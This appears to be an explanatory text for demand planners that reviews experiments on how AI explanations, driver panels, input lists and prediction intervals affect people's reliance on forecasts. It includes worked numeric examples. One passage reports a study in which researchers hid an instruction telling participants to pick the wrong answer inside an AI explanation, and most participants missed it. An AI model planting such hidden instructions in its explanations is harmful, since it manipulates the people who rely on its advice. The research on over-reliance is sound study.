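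The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and the last apartment they saw was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, even though seeing it should have made it easier to object. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

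The evidence is weaker for another odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Showing people the model's workings did not significantly change how far they moved from its price in either experiment, possibly because the apartment was not odd enough.

The three-bathroom apartment is also an example of a missing input. The model's two-input version used only bathrooms and floor area. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms on the screen, and people with the visible model could also see that it ignored bedrooms. A planner has to make the same kind of inference when she knows about a supermarket's extra order and finds no line for it among the drivers. The main result combines the two-input and eight-input versions, so it doesn't show how people handled the missing bedrooms alone. But it gives no reason to expect that people will notice a missing input just because the display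 makes the omission visible.

Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and for them the harm from showing the workings essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the figures had overloaded people, who then failed to notice that the apartment was unusual.

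A busy planning screen could have the same effect, because a planner who is reading five drivers isn't looking at last year's sales. A short warning such as "this product has never had a promotion in a holiday week" might help her more than a sixth driver would.

The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful work, and planners know their products far better than most people know Manhattan property. But spotting this error took no expertise. People without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people with one, probably because the model's high price pulled up the estimates of those who saw it. The model did help a great deal on ordinary apartments.

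### Explanations as persuasion

If people don't use an explanation to look for errors, it may still make them more willing to agree with the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across three datasets, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

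Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. In those studies, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, as Panel A does.

Newer experiments have measured the two kinds of acceptance separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model gave one verdict based on the photographs, one based on the technical details and one based on both. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

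| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the plainest, but the gap hardly changed. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly, so people scored better mostly by agreeing with it more often.

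Splitting the advice by source made people worse at catching errors. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the combined verdict, with or without an explanation, overrode it 41.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for those who also saw the separate verdicts. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and had no detectable effect on acceptance of wrong advice. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so the results do not establish that explanations selectively increase acceptance of right advice.

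The harm from showing the separate verdicts came from cars on which they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, but people still took it as confirmation. Showing the verdicts cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0% when they agreed, but barely changed the rate when they conflicted (46.2% and 46.7%).

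Driver panels could mislead planners in a similar way. If the promotion, the holiday and the weather all push the forecast up, the planner may feel that three independent pieces of evidence support it. But all three bars come from the same model, which can be wrong about all of them.

Written explanations may be especially persuasive. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered on their own, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw the importance of each input as coloured cells in a table, a bar chart or a text. Across all the groups, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. So they could tell right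 suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but the explanations don't seem to have been the reason.

After reading a text, participants with no previous experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them almost regardless of whether it supported the right answer. This comparison is exploratory. The researchers also tested texts and bar charts in a later round with a different AI, so the format may not explain all of the difference from the other groups.

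In the same experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with every participant's own choice on that task, so they had little reason to read on. In almost 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. A planner with several hundred products may well read just as quickly when a forecast looks about right, and she will then miss an error that looks plausible, however good the explanation is.

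Language models can now write an explanation for every forecast. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and then justify each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants, recruited online, were no more accurate with the explanations than with the prediction alone.

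People followed the AI more often, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral explanations. The extreme versions used exaggerated language, which may have put people off. A neutral tone, which most planning tools would aim for, is therefore not enough to make generated text safe.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. When people saw only the prediction, they were noticeably more willing to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, and the explanations reduced this difference. The result is tentative and may not carry over to planning. GPT-4o was justifying its own answers, whereas a language model in a planning tool would usually describe drivers from a separate forecasting model.

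Reviews of the wider research are also discouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Another analysis they cite found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. These averages cover many kinds of task, so some tasks may be exceptions.

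### Mazes and other answers people can check

Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and varied how much effort the task took and how much people gained from getting it right. In some situations, explanations reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and Jörke argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. On this view, someone may accept a wrong answer because checking it looks like too much work, rather than because they are gullible.

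*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the general argument that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. For example, finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but if the AI draws its path, a person can follow the line in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. The person then accepts the good answers quickly and saves their effort for the bad ones.

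A list of important inputs usually offers no such check, because it describes how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld give two reasons why it seldom exposes a wrong one:

- The model can be wrong for a believable reason. "Promotion +275" looks sensible even when this type of promotion usually sells 500 extra cases.
- The model can be right for a reason that looks wrong. If the software credits 220 cases to the holiday and only 120 to the promotion, because the two always occur together in its data, a planner may raise a forecast that needed no change.

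Faithfulness doesn't remove either problem, but demand planners still need it. A planner who uses "promotion +275" to avoid counting the promotion twice needs the model to have added 275 for the promotion. Fok and Weld say that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation that lets people check the answer is more useful than a faithful one that doesn't, but this claim is too strong for demand planning.

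To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted earlier results on 29 tasks by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This did not happen in 21 of the other 24 tasks. The remaining three are unclear because people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Eighteen of the 29 tasks used some form of feature importance, which is the type of explanation driver panels give, and none of them was among the five successes.

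The pattern is striking, but the researchers decided what counted as checkable after they knew the results. The five successes also come from mazes and questions with a definite answer, which may differ from predicting prices or crime in ways other than checkability. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and a company might be satisfied if planners caught a few more bad forecasts.

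Fok and Weld accept that feature importance can expose an obvious fault, but they think such cases are rare. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. An equally obvious fault in planning would be a July forecast that lists "Christmas +600" as a driver.

A recent experiment on fact-checking fits their argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with an AI's verdict. The workers could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Some saw a written explanation of the verdict, some saw a written explanation of how certain the AI was, and the rest saw only the verdict with a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had relied on.

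The workers used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The gap between these rates was 37 points without an explanation, 37 with the text about the verdict and 39 with the text about certainty, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The workers said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. A well-written text therefore added very little for people who could look at the evidence themselves, but the experiment can't show how much the documents helped because every group had them.

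Workers also seem to have read the texts in place of some of the documents. Without a text, 83% of workers opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received one. The groups judged the verdicts about equally well. In a planning tool, though, a summary of the drivers might discourage a planner from opening the sales history, which could be the only place where an error is visible.

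The results from other tasks also mostly fit this argument. The note about the strange apartment worked because it gave people information about the apartment. The used-car explanations described how the AI reached its verdict and gave people no new evidence about the car. In the retail experiment, people could recognise large errors because the software used the actual sales to build the explanation. But none of these experiments varied only how easy an answer was to check, so they support the argument without proving it.

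### What a planner can check

A planner can't check a sales forecast the way she could check a path through a maze, because next week's demand is partly chance. Suppose two weeks look identical in advance and the model forecasts 1,400 cases for both. Customers buy 1,390 cases in the first week but only 1,100 in the second, because of an unexpected storm. Judging by sales alone, the planner should have accepted the first forecast and overridden the second, although she couldn't tell them apart when she decided.

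Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the person had good reason to expect the model to do better than they would. A company can apply this by judging a driver panel only on errors a planner could have found at the time, which includes the cancelled promotion but not the storm.

The planner can check some of the forecast's inputs, and seeing the size of each driver in the panel helps her decide where a check is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and Jörke describe this calculation. For example, "promotion +275" justifies looking at the retailer's latest plan or calling the sales team, but a driver of five cases doesn't.

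The check still has to be worth the planner's time. If it takes a minute and one promotion in 100 has been cancelled without anyone updating the calendar, she spends 100 minutes on average to find one error. In the drinks example, the model would forecast 350 fewer cases without the promotion. At €1 to store each surplus case, finding the error saves about €350. That may justify the time, but she may well stop checking after 50 promotions without an error. Software that compares the two calendars every night would find the same error more cheaply and would keep checking.

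If the model is missing an input, such as the supermarket's extra order, the driver list has no line for it that the planner could check. It is a separate question whether a list of plausible drivers makes her less likely to think of the order.

When the model has learned a relationship wrongly, the planner can see the wrong figure but has nothing to compare it with. Fok and Weld describe a similar difficulty in a maze with three exits, where an AI has to pick the nearest. Seeing a path to the chosen exit doesn't show that the choice is correct, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit, but they haven't tested this.

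For the soft drink, the equivalent would be to show the results of earlier promotions next to the driver. If the last four promotions of this type sold 480, 510, 530 and 490 extra cases, the model's 275 looks low, and the planner has a reason to ask why. She might find that the earlier promotions all ran in hot weather and that the lower estimate is right this time. The past figures are also estimates, because nobody knows exactly how much the drink would have sold without the promotions. But she can learn something from them about the drink's customers, which she could not learn from another bar describing the model's calculation.

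## Adding what the planner knows and the model does not

Planners override forecasts for several reasons, and software can address most of them. If the model is a poor fit for the sales history, a better model of the same history may fix the problem. If its forecasts are usually too high, the company can subtract the bias. If empty shelves cost more than leftover stock, the company can hold safety stock. But software can't calculate the supermarket chain's extra order for 300 cases from past sales, so the forecast stays too low unless someone changes it.

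The strongest reason for a planner to override a forecast is relevant information that the model lacks. But company records contain only weak evidence that planners use such information well. They may have little of it, or they may combine it badly with the model's forecast. If the same kind of news arrives every month, the company should make it an input to the model.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose testing whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks by comparing instances the algorithm cannot distinguish. Suppose 50 past weeks had the same season, price and promotion, so the model forecast 1,400 cases for each, but actual sales varied. If sales were higher in the weeks when the planner raised the forecast than in the weeks when she lowered it, she was probably using something outside the model's data. If her changes had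 no relation to sales, she was only adding noise.

A planner can pass this test and still make poor forecasts, because the test checks whether she has useful information, not whether she adjusts the forecast by the right amount.

### Averaging with the model

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend towards *naive advice weighting*. They take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and they keep the weight about the same whether or not they know something important that the algorithm lacks:

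final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast.

Here w is the weight that a planner gives her own forecast. If she always splits the difference, w is 0.5.

Suppose the model forecasts 1,400 cases in two different weeks. The planner would forecast 1,200 in both, based on information that both she and the model have, such as past sales and the promotion calendar. In one of the weeks she also knows about the supermarket's extra order, so her forecast for that week is 1,500. In the table, the model is assumed to have interpreted the shared information correctly.

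| | Week with the extra order | Week without private information |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Planner's own forecast | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Average of the two | 1,450 | 1,300 |
| Right answer | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| Error of the average | 250 too low | 100 too low |

In the week with the order, the forecast was 300 cases too low, and the planner added only 50. In the week without private information, she took off 100 cases when she should have left the forecast alone. The same habit makes her rely on the model too much in the week with the order and too little in the other.

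A little algebra shows why a different weight wouldn't solve the problem. Let m be the model's forecast, h the planner's forecast from the shared information, and p the effect of her private information. Her own forecast is h + p and the right answer is m + p, so averaging gives an error of

w(h − m) − (1 − w)p.

In the final forecast, w(h − m) is how much of her disagreement about the shared information remains, and (1 − w)p is how much of her private information is lost. Raising w keeps more of both. The errors in the two weeks are 300 and 0 cases if she gives her own forecast no weight, and 200 and 200 if she gives it full weight. To get both weeks right, she has to start from the model's 1,400 and add only the 300 cases from her private information.

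With these numbers, a planner who can't stop averaging would do better to accept every forecast, unless extra orders came in during more than two-thirds of the weeks.

Averaging two forecasts is generally reasonable because their errors often partly cancel out. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1990 study in which Blattberg and Hoch improved on buyers' forecasts of catalogue fashion sales by giving the buyers and a model equal weight. Fixed weights make sense for an analyst who has both forecasts but can't see what the buyer knew. A planner can do better because she knows whether she has heard something new.

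Planners may change forecasts without new information partly because they are overconfident. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, and less because they doubted the AI.

People may also treat the two forecasts as separate evidence when they rest partly on the same data, an error called correlation neglect. For example, if last month's strong sales raised both the planner's forecast and the model's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, for a person who has private information and also receives an AI's recommendation. In their model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to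 what the person already knows.

### Three experiments on demand forecasts

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested their idea in three experiments. In the first, held online, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected bias towards a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The next experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses without explaining how it combines them. This reduced prediction error by 25%.

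For the soft drink, feature transparency could be one line on the screen: "This forecast uses past sales, prices, promotions and public holidays." The planner can then leave the promotion alone, because it is on the list, and add 300 cases for the supermarket's order, which is not. Her feeling that 1,400 is too high comes from past sales, which are also on the list, so she has no good reason to act on it. Without that line, she can't be sure whether the model already includes the order, so she may hedge by adding only part of the 300 cases.

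A list of inputs also avoids the overconfidence that a readable rule can cause, because it contains no calculation for planners to repeat. People who could repeat the bread algorithm's calculation often thought they could beat it.

In the last experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging at all. Their intervention encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information, and error fell by 34%.

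These effects are large for such simple measures, and about what one would expect if averaging had caused much of the error. Undoing a 20% increase in error takes a 17% reduction, and undoing a 61% increase takes a 38% reduction, so both 25% and 34% are in the expected range. But the two figures come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference between them doesn't measure how much the last intervention adds to feature transparency.

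The news real planners get can be much less definite than "an extra 300 cases". If the chain is only 60% likely to place the order, the expected effect is 0.6 × 300 = 180 cases. The planner has to estimate the 60% herself, and a list of inputs can't help her do it.

The list also has to tell planners exactly what each driver measures in the model. For Kechyn's grocery model, the promotions entry would have to read "promotions in the past 90 days", because the model had no data on planned promotions.

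### Asking for the adjustment

A company can also change the question it asks the planner. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong study forecasting software that uses a person's judgement as one of its inputs. A company would usually ask the person for a direct forecast, such as how many cases customers will buy. They propose asking instead for a *private information adjustment*, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. In the week with the supermarket's order, the planner's direct forecast is 1,500 and her private information adjustment is +300.

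The software can add 300 to its own 1,400 and get 1,700. The 1,500 is much harder to use because it mixes the order with the planner's reading of the shared information. To recover the 300, the software would need the forecast she would have made without the order, which is 1,200. If she always forecast exactly 200 cases less than the model from the same information, the software could estimate that gap from past weeks and correct for it. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that neither question has an advantage for such a perfectly consistent forecaster.

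People are inconsistent, so on another day the planner might have looked at the same sales history and forecast 1,050 or 1,350. This random error affects her direct forecast but not her adjustment.

Suppose her reading of the shared information varies with a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of 150 cases, and her estimate of the order varies with a standard deviation of 50. If the two errors are independent, the scatter in her direct forecast is

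√(150² + 50²) ≈ 158 cases,

while the scatter in her adjustment is only 50. If her information about the order were vaguer, with a standard deviation of 200, the figures would be 250 and 200. The advantage of asking for the adjustment would shrink from 108 cases to 50. This sketch leaves out the possibility that the software gives unreliable forecasts less weight, but it shows the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues derive. The advantage grows with the random error people make in using public information, meaning the data the algorithm also has, and shrinks with the random error they make in using private information. Controlled experiments with students and workers on Mechanical Turk supported these predictions.

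Kesavan and colleagues found that a spare-parts merchant's override reduces scatter only if its useful information outweighs the noise it adds. Asking for the adjustment also helps meet this condition, because it keeps the information about the supermarket's order and leaves out the noise from rereading the sales history. In a week without news, the natural answer is zero, so the forecast doesn't change.

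A planner can say what the model is missing only if she knows what it already uses. Otherwise she may enter +275 for a promotion that the model has already included, so the question and the list of inputs belong on the same screen. Asking her to choose a reason code for her override is less precise, because she can still type a new total of 1,450 and choose "customer order" without stating how much the order adds.

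### Forecasts of pop singles

If software already handles the sales history, it might be better not to show planners that history. Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a field study of the music industry.

Ninety-two managers who find and develop artists for record companies in Germany and Britain predicted where new pop singles would enter the Top 100 charts. Each manager made 40 forecasts from a set of 210 real singles, two to three weeks before the singles entered the charts. For each single, they saw a profile with a 30-second audio sample and facts about the artist and record label. Some profiles also had contextual data, such as radio play, reviews and spending on retail campaigns, some had historical data, such as the chart positions of the artist's earlier releases, and some had both.

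The researchers then built the best linear model they could from the facts in the profiles. They measured how much of the model's unexplained variation the managers' forecasts could explain. The forecasts explained 7% of it when historical data was present and 14% when it was absent. Contextual data raised the share by about four percentage points without historical data but only one point with it.

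Seifert and colleagues therefore recommend that a company relying on managers' forecasts alone show the managers both kinds of data. The managers' average error was 12.8 chart positions with both and 23.6 with neither. If the company combines the managers' forecasts with those of a statistical model, they recommend showing managers only the contextual data.

The comparison behind this advice has a serious weakness. Managers saw historical data for established artists but not for new ones, rather than being randomly assigned to see it or not. The model was also much better at predicting established artists, explaining about 59% of the variation in their chart positions compared with about 33% for new artists (calculated from the correlations in the paper). Managers may have added more for new artists because there was more left for them to add. When both kinds of data were available, the researchers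 found no sign of nonlinear patterns in the model's remaining errors, so there was less for even a very good manager to find.

Part of the 14% could come from managers combining the listed facts in ways that a linear model can't, rather than from private information. For example, they might notice that good reviews help a single only if radio stations also play it.

So the study is a weak reason to hide the sales history from demand planners, who may need it to notice that the model has learned a relationship wrongly. A company can ask planners to adjust for private information and still let them open the history with one click.

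### When people see the AI's reasoning

Feature transparency helps people recognise what the model lacks, but they may not act on it when the screen also shows a persuasive text. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people recruited online.

Participants predicted whether job candidates would be hired, using ratings from 1 to 5 and ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they saw the same two ratings as the AI, education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for an impression from a personal meeting. The AI never received this rating, and the researchers told participants so. The formula that determined the right answers gave personality fit the most weight, 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

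Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw reasoning from a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), in either a brief version with one line of argument or an extensive version with three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, with private information | Accuracy gain from private information |
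|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

People in every group agreed with the AI less once they had private information, as they should have. But agreement fell by about 11.5 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning and by only about nine among those who did. The accuracy gain in both reasoning groups differed significantly from the gain in the group that saw no reasoning, although the difference for brief reasoning was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

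Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and crowded out their own knowledge. Agreement stayed about the same when the reasoning was shortened, and having people decide independently first didn't prevent the effect either.

The effect is modest. People who saw reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the accuracy gain that the others got from private information. Some of the shortfall may also come from how Chen and colleagues calculated the gain, which was by subtracting accuracy in the first half of the experiment from accuracy in the second. In the first half, when the AI was better than the participants, seeing reasoning led people to follow the AI more and made them slightly more accurate. That higher starting point would make their gain smaller even if both groups ended up equally accurate.

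Private information is easier to combine with a demand forecast than with a hiring recommendation. A planner who learns of an extra order can add 300 cases to the model's 1,400, because the order and the forecast are in the same unit. A participant who saw a high personality rating and a "no" from the model had to decide whether the rating was enough to reverse the recommendation. This harder judgement may give a persuasive text more influence. Chen and colleagues also point out that experts might react differently from their participants. Experts may be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning in the language of their field.

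A language model's reasoning differs from a list of drivers because it is the text the model produces while working towards an answer, including its checks on its own work.

The experiment shows that people who know which rating the AI lacks can still lose some of the benefit of that knowledge when the display adds a convincing argument. Everyone in the experiment knew about the missing rating, so it can't show how much knowing helped, and it doesn't contradict the 25% improvement from feature transparency. The loss is a particular risk for planning tools that have a language model write a paragraph about each forecast, because a paragraph about the promotion and the holiday can sound complete without mentioning the supermarket's order.

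Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems in which the AI asks users what they know before it makes a recommendation. This is similar to asking for a private information adjustment, and both require users to realise that they have information the AI doesn't.

### What a short list leaves out

A driver panel usually shows only the few largest drivers, and planners may draw conclusions from what is missing. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this problem theoretically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm sees every fact about a case and chooses a few to show the person making the decision. For example, it might highlight five facts from a long job application.

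They compare two kinds of reader. A naive reader accepts the highlighted facts and fills in the rest with a best guess. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those facts over others. If an application form asks about prizes and the algorithm highlights none, the naive reader assumes the applicant has an average number, while the sophisticated reader suspects there weren't any worth mentioning.

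Guo and Spiess prove that a way of choosing facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly if the readers are naive, because it conveys information through which facts are chosen, and naive readers miss this. The best choice for sophisticated readers is also very hard to compute. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, although this can mean giving up a large benefit for sophisticated ones.

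They also simulated the problem with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated readers' loss, a measure of how bad their decisions were, by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Showing more facts can hurt because a true fact can mislead. If a house with a pool sells for an ordinary price because of something that isn't in the data, mentioning the pool moves the reader's guess in the wrong direction.

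This is weak evidence that a list of top drivers would have the same effect. The readers were simulated, and the algorithm could use all the information about each home, apparently including its price, to choose which facts to show. Planning software has no access to next week's sales when it selects drivers. It also selects them by how much they moved the model's forecast, not by how much they would help the planner.

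A planner can learn from a driver's absence only if its effect would have been large enough to make the list. Suppose the panel shows only the two largest drivers, "promotion +275" and "holiday +125". If the planner knows of a 300-case order, she can infer that the model has probably not counted it, because an effect that large would have been listed. But if she hears that a competitor will cut its prices, and expects this to reduce sales by 40 cases, she can't tell from the list whether the model has already accounted for it, because the effect is too small to appear either way. If she assumes the two lines are everything the model uses, she may subtract 40 cases that the model has already subtracted.

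### Listing inputs and ranking drivers

A list of inputs and a ranking of drivers give the planner different information, though they can look very similar on a screen because both might contain "promotion" and "holiday". The list covers everything the model uses and stays the same from week to week. The ranking covers only the inputs that moved one forecast most, so an input can drop off it and still be in the model.

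Which of them helps depends on what the planner knows:

| What the planner knows | Complete list of inputs | Two largest drivers, with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| A customer has placed an extra order for 300 cases | Shows that the model has no data on the order | Suggests it, because 300 cases would have been near the top |
| A competitor's price cut will cost about 40 cases | Shows whether the model includes competitors' prices | Doesn't show it, because 40 cases is too few for the list |
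| The retailer has cancelled the promotion | Shows that the model uses promotions, but not that the calendar is out of date | Shows that the forecast still includes the promotion |
| The promotion will be twice as big as usual | Shows that the model uses promotions, but not how much it added | Shows the 275 cases that the planner needs to reconsider |

A list of the model's inputs is better than a ranking of its drivers for finding out what the model lacks. The ranking is more useful for correcting errors in what the model already includes. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured a 25% improvement from telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, so a vendor can't claim that figure for a ranking of drivers, particularly one that shows only the top few.

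No experiment seems to have given one group of planners a list of inputs and another a ranking of drivers for the same forecasts. Adding a ranking to the list could improve overrides by showing how much the forecast already allows for a promotion. It could also make planners less willing to add what only they know, which is the effect the reasoning had in the hiring experiment. A company that wants the benefit of feature transparency now can list the inputs its model uses, which requires no attribution method.

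## Showing how sure the model is

A driver panel shows how the model arrived at 1,400 cases, but not how far actual sales are likely to be from that number. Many planning tools therefore also show how sure the model is, in several ways that give planners different information.

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain actual sales with a stated probability. For the soft drink, an 80% interval might run from 1,150 to 1,650 cases. The simplest way to produce one is to collect the model's past errors on similar forecasts and take the range that covers the middle 80% of them. Another way is to train several versions of the model and measure how much their forecasts differ.

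A *confidence score* is a single percentage that gives the chance that the model is right. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is usually the probability the model assigns to its answer. For a sales forecast, the vendor has to decide how close counts as right, so two tools could show different scores for the same forecast. If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the interval above implies a 53% chance that sales will be within 10% of the forecast and an 85% chance that they will be within 20%.

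A *past accuracy record* compares earlier forecasts with actual sales, for example "over the past year, this forecast missed by 11% on average". It describes typical weeks, so it stays the same in a week that is unusually hard to predict.

Finally, a tool can compare this week's inputs with the model's training data and warn planners if the case is unusual, such as a 60% discount when the largest in the data was 30%. The warning means that the other measures of certainty may be unreliable this week, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low.

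None of these measures reflects information the model lacks. In the week of the supermarket chain's extra order for 300 cases, expected sales are 1,700, but the screen still shows 1,150 to 1,650. In weeks like that, sales would exceed the top of the interval about 60% of the time. Similar past orders would have widened the interval a little for every week, but would not have moved it up in the week of the order. No warning appears, because the model's inputs look normal. A planner who knows about the order should move the whole interval up by 300, to between 1,450 and 1,950, instead of choosing a different number within the old one.

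### Does 80% mean 80%?

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check it, a company needs past forecasts with the intervals the software gave at the time. For 100 forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80 of the outcomes. Chance typically moves that count by about four (√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4), so 76 is no cause for concern, but 60 is.

The overall count can hide large differences between products, as in this invented example:

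| Product group | Forecasts | Sales inside the 80% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sellers | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Promoted products | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| New products | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The software passes the overall test exactly, but its intervals are too wide for steady sellers and far too narrow for new products. With only 20 forecasts in a group, chance alone moves the share of sales results that fall inside the intervals by about nine percentage points, so small groups need a longer history. Forecasts for different products can also miss for the same reason. If a hot week raises sales of 50 drinks at once, those 50 misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

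The company should also count how many outcomes fall above the interval and how many fall below it. For an 80% interval, about ten of every 100 outcomes should fall on each side. If 20 fall above and none below, the interval still contains 80 outcomes, but the company will run out of stock more often than it expects. Sellouts can hide this problem because recorded sales can't exceed the stock.

To check confidence scores, the company groups forecasts with similar scores and counts how many in each group were right. It can use the same groups to correct poor scores. For their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues sorted an AI's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

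Intervals can be well calibrated but uninformative. If software gives every week the same wide range, the ranges can pass a calibration test, but planners can't use them to see which weeks are hard to predict.

### Ordering more than the forecast

An interval is most useful when the drinks company decides how much to stock. Suppose the company loses €4 in profit on each case it can't supply and pays €1 to store each case left over. By the rule from the bread experiment, it should stock enough to meet demand with probability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

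Under a normal distribution, the top of an 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations above the forecast. Here that distance is 250 cases, so the standard deviation is 250 / 1.28 ≈ 195. The level that covers demand 80% of the time is 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast:

Q = 1,400 + 0.84 × 195 ≈ 1,564 cases.

The table compares this with two other choices. It ignores any stock already in the warehouse.

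| Cases stocked | Chance of running out | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (the forecast) | 50% | €389 |
| 1,564 (the best order) | 20% | €273 |
| 1,650 (top of the interval) | 10% | €296 |

A planner who sees a forecast of 1,400 and a recommended order of 1,564 may think the software has made a mistake and cut the order to 1,400. Unless she has information the model lacks, this cut costs €116 a week on average, because expected sales are the right amount to stock only if running out costs the same as having cases left over.

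As with the bread orders, she won't necessarily learn from experience, because the smaller order turns out cheaper whenever customers want fewer than about 1,433 cases, which happens in 57% of weeks. The loss comes from the other weeks. If customers want 1,650 cases, her order costs €1,000 and the recommended one costs €344.

Showing planners the interval may not be enough to prevent this. In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson, 2010), people set production levels for the following week using a single forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. Producing too little cost either twice or half as much per unit as producing too much. The intervals didn't improve their decisions, and people who had them responded less well to the difference in costs.

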